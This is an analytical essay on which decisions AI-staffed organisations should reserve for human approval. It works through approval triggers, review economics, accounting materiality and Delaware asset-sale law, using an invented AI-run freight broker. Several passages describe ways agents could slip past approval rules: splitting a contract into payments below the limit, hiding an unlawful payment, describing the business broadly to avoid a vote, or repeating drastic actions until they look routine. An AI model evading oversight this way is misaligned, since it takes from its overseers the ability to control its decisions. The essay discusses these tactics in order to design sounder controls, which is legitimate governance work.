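# Which Decisions Need Human Approval: Defining High-Consequence Decisions in Organisations Run by AI

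## The question a human-approval rule has to answer

A human-approval rule bars an AI system from taking certain decisions until a person has agreed to them. Firms have long applied similar rules to staff. For example, a purchasing clerk may order paper but needs a director's signature to buy a lorry. Interest in applying such rules to AI has grown with the spread of agents, which are AI systems that use tools to do things such as send messages, move money or run code. An AI-staffed organisation is a firm, government agency or military unit in which agents do most of the work and take most of the routine decisions. Proposals for keeping such organisations under human direction usually leave routine decisions to the agents and reserve "high-consequence" decisions for people, so someone has to define which decisions are high-consequence.

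The companies that build the most capable AI systems are already the closest to being staffed by AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects what these companies have disclosed. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time. Agents led 26 per cent of its research and development work that month, up from under 1 per cent in February, where leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise. People review less than 0.01 per cent of what the agents inside these companies do. Public sources indicate that people still make the consequential go/no-go decisions, such as whether to release a model. Pistillo and colleagues count a decision as consequential if a mistake would do serious harm or be difficult to undo. They want each company to disclose which decisions it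 will not delegate, confidentially to the government, in its published safety reports, or both. The companies now disclose this kind of information voluntarily and use different measures, so outsiders cannot easily compare which decisions they reserve for people.

### Why reserve decisions for people at all

The worry behind these proposals is that organisations could drift away from what people want even while each AI system in them correctly follows its own local instructions. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) start from the observation that economies, states and cultures serve human wants tolerably well, and give two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need human labour and thought to run, which gives ordinary people an influence over them that nobody had to design. A state that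 lives on taxes, for instance, depends on its citizens' work and cooperation. If AI replaces the workers and officials, that influence weakens. Competition makes the problem worse, because a firm that keeps strict human oversight runs more slowly than rivals that do not.

Kulveit and colleagues base this argument on incentives and historical analogy. They do not measure drift in any firm, but they suggest ways to do so, such as tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems.

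One remedy on their list is regulation that mandates human oversight of critical decisions. In *Keeping Humans in the Loop*, OpenAI co-founder Schulman (2023) had already sketched a version of this for companies, militaries and governments run by AI. The AI would have to ask a person before any "consequential action", and the person would have to understand the reasons, costs and benefits rather than just click "okay". The AI might therefore need to teach the person the background and even set a quiz. Schulman left others to define "consequential action" and gave only two examples, a transaction of sufficiently high value and the firing of an employee.

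The people who proposed the remedy also doubt it. Schulman expected strong pressure to drop the requirement because it slows everything down. He thought its most serious flaw was that regulators would stretch it to protect jobs, as he said had happened with conductors on the New York subway. Kulveit and colleagues add that the more value a restriction sacrifices, the greater the incentive to get round it, and they regard such limits as mostly stopgaps. Both points favour a narrow rule that sacrifices little value.

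According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each handover of work to agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled while the handovers together gradually disempower people. A rule that covers only large decisions will miss this drift when it happens through small ones. An approval rule therefore seems unlikely to stop the drift by itself, but it can plausibly keep people in charge of the decisions that would entrench it, such as abolishing a human post or loosening the approval rule.

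### What counts as one decision, which trigger applies, who approves

The example used here is an invented freight broker run by AI agents. A freight broker finds lorries for companies with goods to move and keeps a margin on each load. The firm has annual revenue of $200 million, assets of $80 million and a pre-tax profit of $10 million. Its agents take 100,000 actions a day, where an action is a single step such as one payment or one command. Four human officers are available to approve the actions that need approval under the rule.

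Suppose the agents plan to commit the broker to one haulier for three years at $50,000 a month, or $1.8 million in all. Arranging the contract takes perhaps a few hundred actions, such as requests for quotes, a credit check, emails and a signature, and 36 monthly payments follow. An approval rule has to define which of these count as one decision. With a limit of $100,000, an officer sees the contract before the agents sign if the rule applies to its total value, but never sees it if the rule applies to each payment separately.

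The rule also needs a trigger, the condition that obliges an agent to stop and obtain human approval. A trigger stated as a number, such as a sum of money, is a threshold. The right number is not obvious, since $1.8 million is 0.9 per cent of the broker's annual revenue but 18 per cent of its annual profit.

The rule also has to specify who can approve a decision. It could accept any of the four officers, only the one who knows haulage contracts, or two of them together, and it should cover times when none of them answers. *AgenticOS* (2026) is a design for an operating system that confines agents to permitted operations. It is based on the view that a system can determine whether an agent may start a class of operation, but cannot hand final responsibility for a signed contract or a transfer of funds to an automated executor. High-risk decisions therefore need an identifiable person to authorise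 them.

Technical guidance tends to concentrate on the trigger. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains a compact example, under which an agent must escalate to a person if any one of the following holds:

- its probability of success falls below a set confidence level;
- the action is on a list of irreversible actions;
- the cost exceeds the agent's spending limit.

A programmer could implement this rule in an afternoon. But for the haulage contract, it doesn't specify whether "cost" means $50,000 or $1.8 million, or who should receive the request. And if the agent supplies the estimate for the confidence test, an overconfident agent will refer too few decisions to people.

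### The triggers in Singapore's framework

The most developed official guidance on this point comes from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government regulator. Its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), now in version 1.5, advises organisations that deploy agents to define checkpoints at which an agent needs human approval, and suggests four kinds of trigger. The right-hand column below applies these triggers to the invented broker.

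| Trigger | Examples in the framework | At the freight broker |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions and decisions | Editing sensitive data; final decisions in fields such as healthcare or law; actions that may trigger liability | Accepting responsibility for a cargo |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data; sending communications; making payments | Every email to a haulier and every payment |
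| Outlier or atypical behaviour | Opening a system outside the agent's scope of work; choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median | Paying far above the usual rate for a route |
| User-defined limits | Purchases above an amount that the user sets | A customer's own ceiling on the price of a load |

Read literally, the examples of irreversible actions cover most of what a freight broker does, since its business is mostly messages and payments. IMDA plainly does not intend people to approve all of these, and says that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows "becomes impractical at scale". The broker has 25,000 actions a day for each officer, so an eight-hour shift allows a little over one second per action.

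More staff could handle more requests, but they would not solve the problem, because people who face a stream of requests stop reading them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a dilemma for designers, in which too many prompts cause approval fatigue, the decline in a reviewer's attention as requests accumulate, and too few allow irreversible damage. Anthropic and Perplexity both identified approval fatigue as a core vulnerability when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology consulted on agent security in 2026. In the same consultation, Microsoft argued for escalating only higher-impact or uncertain actions. Step-by-step approval is also becoming less feasible each year as agents carry out longer and more complicated chains of action. Researchers, developers and governments have largely settled on the same response, which is to require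 human decisions at points chosen according to the action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, and to cover the rest with monitoring, batch review and checks by other AI systems.

That response identifies the right considerations, but nobody has set how risky or sensitive an action must be to need approval. IMDA gives examples of "high-stakes" but does not define the term. Its framework has no rule for counting actions together when an agent has split them, so the 36 payments to the haulier could pass one by one. It advises that approvers have the expertise to evaluate what they see and gives examples of how teams might divide responsibility, but it does not assign more consequential decisions to higher-ranking approvers.

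Some of this vagueness is deliberate, because IMDA writes for banks, hospitals and software firms and expects each to fill in the detail. One of its case studies describes how Dayos, which sells business automation, did this before handing internal IT requests to an agent. It scored every type of request on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review it at each step. The agent handles about 60 per cent of requests alone, such as password resets, and a sample is audited every two weeks. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer must approve the fix. The agent does not touch the remaining 10 per cent, which includes security changes. This method suits familiar types of work, but it helps less with decisions the organisation has never faced before, which include many weighty ones.

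How a rule handles unfamiliar decisions depends largely on its default. If the rule only lists the decisions that need approval, any decision its drafters failed to foresee goes ahead without it. The approval gate in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* instead blocks a list of dangerous actions, permits a list of low-risk ones, and sends everything else to a person. IMDA partly follows this approach. It suggests that systems deny an action when supervisors are unreachable or when an agent attempts something new that no approval policy covers. The stricter default produces more approval requests.

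### What one review is worth

An approval rule can fail by letting a harmful decision go ahead (a miss) or by stopping a harmless one or sending it for review (a false alarm). Lowering the rule's threshold usually reduces misses but increases false alarms, until the extra requests wear the reviewers out and misses begin to rise again.

Misses happen when no trigger fires or when a reviewer approves a harmful decision. The catch rate is the share of harmful decisions reaching a reviewer that the reviewer stops. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring something very close to this inside AI companies by planting deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and counting how many the human approvers override. The US Transportation Security Administration similarly tests its baggage screeners by projecting images of fictitious weapons onto live X-ray feeds. No AI company has yet published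 such a test of its human reviewers.

With these terms it is possible to put a rough value on sending one decision to a person. Let p be the chance that the decision is harmful, L the loss if it is, d the catch rate and c the cost of the review, including the delay. Without a review the expected loss is p × L. With one, the reviewer stops a share d of the harmful cases, so the expected loss falls to p × L × (1 − d), and the firm pays c. The difference is the value of the review:

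V = p × L × d − c

Suppose a decision at the broker has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being harmful and would lose $500,000 if it were. The reviewer catches half of harmful decisions, and the review costs $100. Then V = 0.001 × $500,000 × 0.5 − $100 = $150, so the review is worthwhile. Setting V to zero gives the loss at which a review just pays for itself, L = c / (p × d), which here is $200,000. On these assumptions, the broker should send an officer the decisions that could lose more than $200,000 and let the rest proceed without review.

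All the inputs are invented, and changing them moves the break-even point a lot. If the officers catch only one harmful decision in ten, it rises from $200,000 to $1 million. If the agents make errors ten times as often, it falls to $20,000. For an ordinary load on which the broker could lose $2,000, a $100 review prevents an expected loss of $1. Reviewing all 100,000 daily actions would cost $10 million, which would use up the year's profit in a single day.

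Delay may well be the larger part of c. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic report that sessions with its Claude models are "around 80% idly waiting for human input". The cost of wrongly refusing a good decision also belongs in c. If the broker's officers reject one harmless proposal in a hundred and each rejection forfeits $5,000 of profit, every review costs about $50 more, and the break-even loss rises to roughly $300,000.

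The formula also makes Singapore's triggers easier to compare. A high-stakes trigger selects for a large L. Irreversibility also affects L, because if someone can correct a mistake the next morning, the loss is only the cost of correcting it. Atypical behaviour suggests that p may be higher than usual, and a user's own limit reflects how much that user is prepared to lose. None of the four triggers concerns d, even though review adds nothing when no officer can judge the decision, however much is at stake. Dayos did address d by asking whether human review was realistic.

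The formula leaves out three considerations, which matter most for the decisions that prompted the proposals. First, it treats ruin as merely a large loss. A decision with one chance in 100,000 of destroying the broker's entire $80 million of assets has a V of only $300, but a ruined firm could not make up the loss on later decisions. Second, it ignores legitimacy. People may believe that a human should decide whether to dismiss a worker or close a depot, even where an agent would decide as well or better. Third, it ignores accountability. Under the formula, a review with a catch rate of zero should be abolished. A named approver would still give a court, a customer or a shareholder someone to question, though that may be worth little if the approver could not tell a good proposal from a bad one.

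L does not include losses that have no price. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* gives as examples the dignity of work and people's ability to direct their own lives, which count for little when a company assesses its own risks. Schulman's case of the fired employee involves losses of this kind. The broker's own loss from a wrongful dismissal might be a few months' pay and some legal fees, far below $200,000, so a rule built only on the formula would let an agent go ahead without approval.

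## Financial size and the test of materiality

When a loss can be measured in money, the simplest rule is to require human approval above a set amount. An agent can compare a payment with a limit without understanding the business, and an outsider can check afterwards whether the agent followed the limit. Choosing the limit is harder. Securities law and accounting have worked for decades on a similar problem called materiality, the test of whether a fact or an error would matter to a reasonable investor. Companies must not mislead investors about material facts, and auditors check that their accounts contain no material errors.

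### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The American definition of materiality comes from *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a takeover. National Industries had bought 34 per cent of TSC and put five nominees on its board of ten. The board then proposed to sell all of TSC's assets to National, and the shareholders had to vote. One shareholder, Northway, sued because the document sent to shareholders left out several facts, including that National's president now chaired TSC's board.

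A lower court had counted a fact as material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard too low and required a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider the fact important in deciding how to vote or, put another way, would see it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information. The Court feared that a lower test might lead managers afraid of being sued to "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information". False alarms likewise bury the people who review an agent's requests in trivial information.

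Under the "total mix" standard, importance also depends on what the reader already knows. TSC's voters knew about National's 34 per cent stake and its five directors, so the Court declined to rule that the omitted detail about the chairman was material as a matter of law. An officer at the freight broker who knows a haulier well learns little from another routine renewal, but would want to know that the haulier had lost its insurance, even though that fact has no monetary amount.

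In *Basic Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court applied the test to an event that might never happen. Basic publicly denied three times in 1977 and 1978 that it was negotiating a merger, although its officers had been discussing one with a buyer since 1976. Shareholders who sold their stock before the merger was announced sued. The Court held that materiality depends on balancing the event's probability against its magnitude for the company, and rejected Basic's argument that talks become material only when the parties agree on price and structure. A merger can end a small company's existence, so talks about one can be material even when they are likely to fail.

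The Court's test is close to the p × L in the formula for the value of a review, but the Court wrote of balancing probability and size, not multiplying them, and it set no threshold. Suppose the broker's agents open talks about selling all its assets for $80 million, with a 2 per cent chance of a deal. The probability times the price is $1.6 million, nearly as much as the $1.8 million haulage contract. A spending limit would not stop the agents from opening these talks, because the first email costs nothing.

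The U.S. Supreme Court's *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011) dealt with weak evidence of a large problem. Matrixx sold a cold remedy, Zicam, that allegedly accounted for about 70 per cent of its sales. Investors claimed that the company knew some patients had lost their sense of smell after using it, including ten seen by one doctor, and kept quiet while forecasting strong growth. When the press reported that the US drug regulator was looking into complaints, the share price fell by about 12 per cent. Matrixx argued that such reports could not be material without a statistically significant number of cases, and the Court rejected that requirement. But the Court added, in passages quoted in Morgan Lewis' *Manufacturer Can Be Sued for Failing to Disclose Adverse Reports*, that statistical significance remains relevant, that companies need not disclose every report, and that the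 mere existence of reports is not enough. Whether reports are material depends on their source, content and context.

An approval rule could make Matrixx's mistake by waiting for statistical significance. If the broker's agents use a new packing method for most of their business and it seems to be damaging cargo, an officer should probably hear about the first few credible complaints, even if there are too few for a statistical test.

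### How auditors turn the test into a number

A court can judge materiality on the facts of a single dispute, but an auditor needs a figure, because they have to decide in advance how closely to examine many thousands of entries. *AS 2105* (2010), from the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, requires the auditor to set a specified amount but prescribes no percentage. *ISA (UK) 320* (2016), from the UK's Financial Reporting Council, describes the usual method, in which the auditor chooses a benchmark, such as profit or revenue, and applies a percentage to it. Its examples are 5 per cent of pre-tax profit for a manufacturer and 1 per cent of revenue or expenses for a not-for-profit body. *Materiality and Its Practicalities*, from the accountancy body CPA Ireland, gives a fuller list of common percentages.

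The table applies these percentages to the freight broker. It assumes that the broker pays tax at 25 per cent and owes $40 million.

| Benchmark | Common percentage | Broker's figure | Materiality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-tax profit | 5% | $10 million | $500,000 |
| Profit after tax | 5–10% | $7.5 million | $375,000–$750,000 |
| Revenue | 0.5–1% | $200 million | $1 million–$2 million |
| Total assets | 1–2% | $80 million | $800,000–$1.6 million |
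| Net assets | 2–5% | $40 million | $800,000–$2 million |

The largest figure is more than five times the smallest. The haulage contract would need approval under either profit benchmark but might not under revenue, so whoever picks the benchmark largely decides whether approval is needed. Revenue gives a high figure here because a broker passes most of its revenue on to hauliers. Profit is a better guide to what the firm can afford to lose, but it varies more from year to year. If pre-tax profit fell to $1 million in a bad year, the 5 per cent figure would fall to $50,000 and many more decisions would need approval.

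The FRC lets auditors deal with this by using a normalised profit based on past results or by switching to a steadier benchmark such as revenue. An approval rule should allow less freedom, because at the broker a switch from profit to revenue could raise the limit from $500,000 to $2 million. People should choose the benchmark beforehand, and agents should not be able to change it.

Auditors then plan their search around a lower figure, because small errors can add up to a large one. The FRC calls this figure performance materiality, and the PCAOB calls it tolerable misstatement. In its standard, as updated in September 2025, the FRC calls this danger aggregation risk, the probability that uncorrected and undetected errors together exceed materiality.

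Neither regulator specifies how far apart the two figures should be. Suppose the broker's auditor sets materiality at $500,000 and performance materiality at three-quarters of that, $375,000. A search designed to catch errors of $500,000 could miss $400,000 errors in two accounts, a total of $800,000. A search designed to catch errors of $375,000 should find both, though it might still miss two errors of $300,000. For the same reason, an approval limit for single decisions should be well below the total loss the firm can bear. The gap may need to be wider at an AI-staffed firm, since agents using the same model may repeat one mistake across many decisions.

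Both standards also provide for lower figures in sensitive areas. The PCAOB's example is a transaction with a related party, where there may be a conflict of interest, and the FRC's examples include managers' pay. The broker could do the same by setting, say, a general limit of $200,000 and a limit of $5,000 for payments to any business connected with its officers.

Size is easier to test for than the other considerations. Both regulators accept that auditors cannot usually design a search for errors that matter only because of their nature, so auditors search by size and then judge the nature of what they find. An approval rule has the same limitation, because software can compare every payment with a set amount but cannot so easily recognise a small payment that matters for another reason.

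### Why 5 per cent is only a starting point

In a 1998 speech, Arthur Levitt, chairman of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), complained of companies that "intentionally record errors within a defined percentage ceiling" and then excuse them as too small to matter (quoted in FindLaw's *SEC Release On Materiality In Financial Disclosure*). SEC staff responded in 1999 with *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (SAB 99), which sets out the staff's interpretation and is not a formal rule of the Commission.

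The bulletin begins with a company whose errors overstate its profit by 4 per cent. The managers and the auditor let them stand because no item is wrong by more than 5 per cent. The staff's answer is that they may not assume this. A percentage can support a preliminary assumption, but exclusive reliance on one has "no basis in the accounting literature or the law". A smaller error may well be material if, for example, it:

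- turns a loss into a profit, or hides a change in the trend of earnings;
- hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts;
- affects whether the company complies with regulations or with a loan covenant, a condition in a loan agreement;
- increases managers' pay, for instance by triggering a bonus;
- conceals an unlawful transaction.

In most of these cases a small sum has large consequences because it crosses some other threshold. Suppose the broker's bank may demand repayment of a $30 million loan if the broker's cash falls below $2 million, and the broker has $2.05 million. A payment of $60,000 is 0.6 per cent of annual pre-tax profit, but it would let the bank call in the loan. The broker could program its payment system to check for this, as well as for effects on regulatory limits and officers' bonuses. Concealment is harder to check for, because an agent that hides an unlawful payment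 will not label it unlawful.

SEC staff also told companies not to let errors cancel out. If a company overstates its revenue and its expenses by the same large amount, its profit is correct but its accounts are still misleading. An approval rule likewise needs to count offsetting risks separately. If the broker's agents bet $2 million with one firm that diesel prices will rise and $2 million with another that they will fall, the net position is zero, but the broker could lose heavily if either firm failed to pay.

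In the staff's view, intent does not make an error material, but it can be strong evidence that the error is material, because managers who adjust profits presumably believe that investors will care about the result. By the same logic, an agent's effort to keep a decision below the approval limit is a reason to review that decision.

Immaterial amounts still carry some duties. US companies must keep records in "reasonable detail", meaning the level of detail prudent officials would want in running their own affairs. A deliberate error can break that law even if it is too small to be material. SEC staff qualified this by quoting an earlier chairman, Harold Williams, who said that "thousands of dollars ordinarily should not be spent conserving hundreds". An AI-staffed firm could adopt the same two levels, requiring human approval above the limit and an accurate record of everything below it.

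### Small amounts that build up over years

A test applied afresh each year can miss an error that grows slowly. The SEC's *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 108* (SAB 108, 2006) describes a company that overstates a liability by $20 a year for five years. The common rollover method measures only the error that arose this year, which is $20 and looks immaterial every time. The iron curtain method measures the total error now on the balance sheet, which is $100. SEC staff knew of companies that had used rollover until the accumulated error was so large that correcting it would distort the year's profit. Some of these companies concluded that they should leave the error in their accounts permanently.

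The iron curtain method also has a weakness, because it measures only the error left on the balance sheet at year-end. In a second example, a company records $110 of revenue too early at the end of one year and $50 too early at the end of the next. Its balance sheet at the end of the second year is wrong by $50, but its revenue for that year is wrong by $60, because it leaves out $110 recorded the year before and includes $50 that belongs to the year after. The staff concluded that companies must measure errors both ways and adjust the accounts if either result is material.

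The broker would have the same problem when it gives credit to customers. Suppose its approval limit is $100,000, and its agents raise one customer's credit by $90,000 every year. If the limit applied only to each increase, no officer would review any of them, and the customer could owe $450,000 after five years. Applying it to the total would require an officer's approval in the second year, when the credit would reach $180,000. But if the agents then withdrew all the credit at once, a limit on the total alone would not require approval, because the total would drop to zero, even though the withdrawal might bankrupt the customer. The limit should therefore apply to both the change and the resulting total.

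### What auditors and managers do with the discretion

US auditors rarely disclose the materiality figures they use. *Auditors' Quantitative Materiality Judgments* (Choudhary, Merkley and Schipper, 2019) takes them from documents that the eight largest accounting firms had given to PCAOB inspectors. The sample has 4,284 yearly observations of 2,150 companies between 2005 and 2015. The figures varied substantially around 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, and auditors differed in which benchmark they chose, how they adjusted it and what percentage they applied. The inspectors choose audits they consider risky, so the sample may not represent all audits, though the researchers found their checks for selection bias reassuring.

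Pre-tax profit, revenue and assets together explained about 90 per cent of the variation in the dollar amounts. In a sample that mixes companies of very different sizes, size will explain most of the variation in almost any dollar figure, so this result doesn't show that auditors ignored everything else. The weight auditors gave to each benchmark also changed with circumstances such as the client's financial performance. Eilifsen and Messier (2015), in *Materiality Guidance of the Major Public Accounting Firms*, had found that eight of the largest US firms gave their staff largely the same benchmarks, so much of the spread probably comes from auditors' judgement in applying similar guidance.

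The choice of materiality figure appears to affect what auditors find. Choudhary and colleagues treated a figure as looser the closer it was to the top of the normal range for that client. Looser figures went with fewer hours of audit work, lower fees and smaller proposed corrections. In extreme cases they also went with more restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published. These are correlations, and auditors might choose looser figures for clients whose accounts they trust, but that doesn't explain the extra restatements well, because trustworthy clients should have fewer. The broker's officers would face a similar temptation, because raising the approval limit would save them work at once and any harm would appear later.

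Discretion over materiality also leaves room for managers' self-interest. A company is supposed to issue a restatement when it finds a material error in its past accounts, but it can correct an immaterial error in a less prominent "revision". Some companies have clawback provisions, which let them recover managers' bonuses after certain errors. *Do Firms Conceal Material Misstatements by Reporting Revisions Rather than Restatements?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2019) describes research which found that companies with clawbacks were more likely to correct material errors by revision. The association was stronger for errors that met fewer of the criteria for materiality, where managers could more easily argue that the error was immaterial.

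Numerical thresholds have not prevented abuse in auditing either. Accounting Today's *Some audit disclosures may prompt companies to manipulate earnings* quotes professors who point to the scandals at HealthSouth, Waste Management and Tesco, which showed how companies can record many small errors that together improve their results. The professors also ask whether making auditors publish their thresholds would help managers keep errors below them. It is even harder to keep an approval limit secret from an AI agent, because an agent that applies the limit to its own decisions has to know it.

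Experts have nevertheless largely defended combining a number with judgement. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that those who spoke to an SEC advisory committee on the 25th anniversary of SAB 99 saw no need to rewrite the bulletin, though they thought people might need better training in applying it.

### From checking accounts to approving decisions

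Materiality mostly governs what companies tell investors about events that have already happened. An auditor examines errors already in the books, can revise the threshold partway through the audit, and can ask the company to correct its accounts. But an approval limit has to work before the agent acts, when several of the factors in SAB 99 are hard to apply. An agent signing a contract in March does not know whether the cost will turn the year's profit into a loss, and by the time the company finds out, it is too late to require approval.

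A second obstacle is who makes the judgement. The body that sets US accounting standards, quoted by SEC staff, long ago rejected a general formula because materiality judgements "can properly be made only by those who have all the facts". In an AI-staffed firm the agents usually have the facts, so if the trigger for human review is a full materiality judgement, the agents decide which of their own decisions people see. Company managers have a similar advantage, but auditors, regulators and shareholders can challenge them. The broker would need a substitute for those checks, such as an officer who regularly examines a random sample of the decisions that agents classed as minor.

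Materiality is also defined by what matters to investors, so, like the formula for the value of a review, it gives little weight to harms such as wrongful dismissal.

One part of the doctrine did concern permission beforehand. TSC's shareholders were deciding whether to approve a sale, and the Court was defining what they needed to know first. Its test applies almost word for word to the contents of an approval request. An agent should include any fact that a reasonable officer would be substantially likely to consider important in deciding whether to approve. For the haulage contract, this would cover the lack of a break clause and the haulier's two recent accidents, but not the several hundred messages that led to the deal. The test is less useful for deciding when a request is needed, because it governed only what the company had to disclose once there was going to be a vote, not whether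 TSC's shareholders got one.

### A fixed sum or a percentage

A fixed sum is easy to state and to check, but inflation reduces its real value. At 3 per cent a year, a $100,000 limit will be worth about $55,000 in today's money after 20 years. If the broker also grows, its ordinary contracts will get larger. Unless someone raises the limit, more and more ordinary contracts will exceed it and trigger false alarms.

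A threshold set as a percentage of profit rises with the company's profit, so it lets large companies take large risks without review. For a company with a pre-tax profit of $10 billion, a 5 per cent threshold is $500 million, so an agent could risk $400 million without asking anyone. The company's investors might reasonably regard that as a small matter, but $400 million of damage to customers or neighbours would harm them as much as if a small company had caused it.

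The formula for the value of a review suggests a way to combine the two. Its break-even loss, $200,000 at the broker, does not depend on the size of the firm, so a company a thousand times larger with equally reliable agents and reviewers should use the same figure. The larger company would have more decisions to review, but each review would still be worth its cost. But the formula does not account for losses that would ruin a firm, and how large a loss a firm can survive depends on its size.

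A sensible limit is therefore the lower of a fixed sum, based on the cost and quality of review, and a percentage, based on what the firm can absorb. If these are $200,000 and 5 per cent of pre-tax profit, a small firm earning $1 million would use $50,000, while both the broker and the giant would use $200,000. The broker's materiality is $500,000, so a decision that could lose $300,000 would be immaterial to its auditor but, on these assumptions, worth an officer's time to review. Recalculating the fixed sum each year from current wages and error rates keeps inflation from eroding it.

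Either kind of limit can still measure the wrong thing. The amount that an agent pays may say little about the loss at stake:

- A weekly transfer of $900,000 to hauliers for completed loads carries little risk if the invoices are right, since the broker owes the money anyway.
- The haulage contract commits the broker to $1.8 million, but if business dried up and the broker could resell the lorry space for $1.5 million, it would lose $300,000.
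- An email that accepts responsibility for a $3 million cargo of medicines costs nothing to send.

A limit based on the possible loss would rank these decisions better than one based on price, but the agent that wants to go ahead would usually supply the estimate of the loss, whereas a payment system can read a price without relying on an estimate. The broker could use both. Its payment system would enforce a limit on price, and its officers would decide in advance how to value certain commitments, for instance by counting any acceptance of liability at the full value of the cargo. Even this would miss an agent that lets the firm's insurance lapse by not paying a $40,000 premium, because the agent doesn't pay or sign anything. The officers would need a separate alarm for missed payments.

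## Decisions that change the organisation itself

In company law, a fundamental decision is one that an organisation reserves to its owners because it changes what the organisation is, regardless of how much money is involved. The broker pays its hauliers far more in a year than it would receive for selling half its business, but its owners would expect a say in the sale and not in the payments. Typical fundamental decisions are merging, closing down, selling the whole business and amending the charter, the document that sets out a company's purpose, shares and voting rights.

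### What "substantially all" means

Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so its courts have the most experience with this category. Section 271 of the Delaware Code, *Sale, lease or exchange of assets; consideration; procedure*, lets a board sell "all or substantially all" of a company's assets only if the holders of a majority of the shares agree. The statute does not define "substantially all", so judges have had to decide what it means.

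Delaware courts take their test for when a sale of company assets needs a shareholder vote from *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc* (Quillen, 1974). Signal began in 1922 as an oil company and later bought an aerospace firm and Mack Trucks. In 1973 its board agreed to sell the oil business for more than $480 million, and a shareholder sued to stop the sale, partly because shareholders had not voted on it. Chancellor Quillen held that a board needs a shareholder vote if the assets are "quantitatively vital" to the company and the sale is out of the ordinary and substantially affects the company's existence and purpose. The oil business held 26 per cent of Signal's assets and 41 per cent of its net worth, but produced only about 15 per cent of its revenue and earnings. Signal had also been buying and selling whole businesses for two decades. Quillen concluded that the sale needed no vote.

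The shareholder also complained that the board had carelessly accepted too low a price. The directors had approved the deal in a couple of hours, and at least three of them first heard of it at the meeting. According to the Delaware Supreme Court's *Gimbel v. Signal Companies, Inc* (1974), the trial judge, Quillen, was willing to halt the sale if the shareholder put up $25 million as security. A decision that is not fundamental can therefore still deserve scrutiny because of how it was made.

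Quillen distinguished a company that sells its only business in one transaction from one that changes gradually over many years, giving shareholders chances to object. That distinction is less reassuring for a firm staffed by AI. The broker's agents might spend five years moving from arranging freight to lending money to hauliers, one small product at a time, without taking a step that looked fundamental. The owners could object only if they noticed the change, so they would need a regular report on what business the firm is in.

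*Katz v. Bregman* (Marvel, 1981) gave section 271 its widest reading. Plant Industries, which made steel drums, wanted to sell its Canadian subsidiary. The subsidiary accounted for 51 per cent of Plant's assets, 44.9 per cent of its sales and 52.4 per cent of its pre-tax operating income. Chancellor Marvel blocked the sale until the shareholders approved it, even though half a company is not "substantially all" of it in ordinary English. The Canadian business had made $5.3 million in 1980 while the American operations lost $4.5 million, and Plant intended to make plastic drums after the sale. Marvel called this a "radical departure" from the company's successful line of business.

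*Hollinger Inc. v. Hollinger International, Inc.* (Strine, 2004) narrowed the test again. Hollinger International was selling the group that published London's *Daily Telegraph* for $1.2 billion. The group made up 56–57 per cent of the company's asset value, 49 per cent of its 2003 revenue and 35.7 per cent of its assets at book value. Vice Chancellor Strine read "substantially all" as "essentially everything" rather than "approximately half". The company's Chicago newspapers had earned more than the Telegraph group in each of the previous two years, so a profitable publisher would remain. The controlling shareholder stressed the Telegraph's prestige, including its owner's chance to dine with the Queen. Strine answered that section 271 protects investors' economic interests, and that the price already reflected the prestige. He called *Katz* a striking departure from the statute's wording,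 and the only case in which less than 60 per cent of a company's value had counted as substantially all of it.

The table orders these cases by the share of assets sold and adds three more. *What Constitutes a Sale of “All or Substantially All” of a Company’s Assets* (Weinstein, Banks and Tannenbaum, 2023) discusses *Altieri v. Alexy*, about the cybersecurity company Mandiant, and *Thorpe v. CERBCO*. *Oberly v. Kirby* comes from Faegre Drinker's *Is a Stockholder Vote Necessary?* (2022).

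| Case | Share of assets | What remained | Vote? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gimbel* (1974) | 26% | Trucks and aerospace | No |
| *Altieri* (2023) | About 38%, judged by the price | Cybersecurity services | No |
| *Katz* (1981) | 51% | Loss-making American operations | Yes |
| *Hollinger* (2004) | 56–57% | Profitable newspapers | No |
| *Thorpe* (1995) | 68% | Cash and a barely profitable company | Yes |
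| *Oberly* (1991) | 80% | A fund that still held and sold securities | No |

The business left after a sale predicts whether the sale needed a vote better than the percentage sold does, and no percentage separates the sales that needed a vote from the rest. Strine observed that whenever a court had required a vote, there was great doubt about whether the remaining business was viable.

The outcome can also depend on how broadly a judge describes the business. Mandiant sold a division that had brought in 57 per cent of its revenue the year before, and its share price fell by almost 18 per cent. The court found no fundamental change because Mandiant was a cybersecurity company before and after the sale. Weinstein and colleagues point out that by the same reasoning Plant Industries would have remained a drum company. An agent could try to avoid a vote by choosing the broader description.

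*Gimbel* and *Hollinger* also treated frequent past sales of businesses as evidence that another sale was ordinary. If an approval rule worked like this, agents could make a drastic kind of decision count as routine by repeating it. Any trigger based on atypical behaviour has the same weakness.

The law has been stable. Strine left open whether a company could avoid the vote by selling through a subsidiary, and in 2005 the legislature settled the question by counting the assets of wholly owned subsidiaries as the parent's own. The legislature last amended section 271 in 2010. Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026) lists changes to three other sections, in force since August 2026. The June 2026 update of Faegre Drinker's guide gives the *Gimbel* test as current law.

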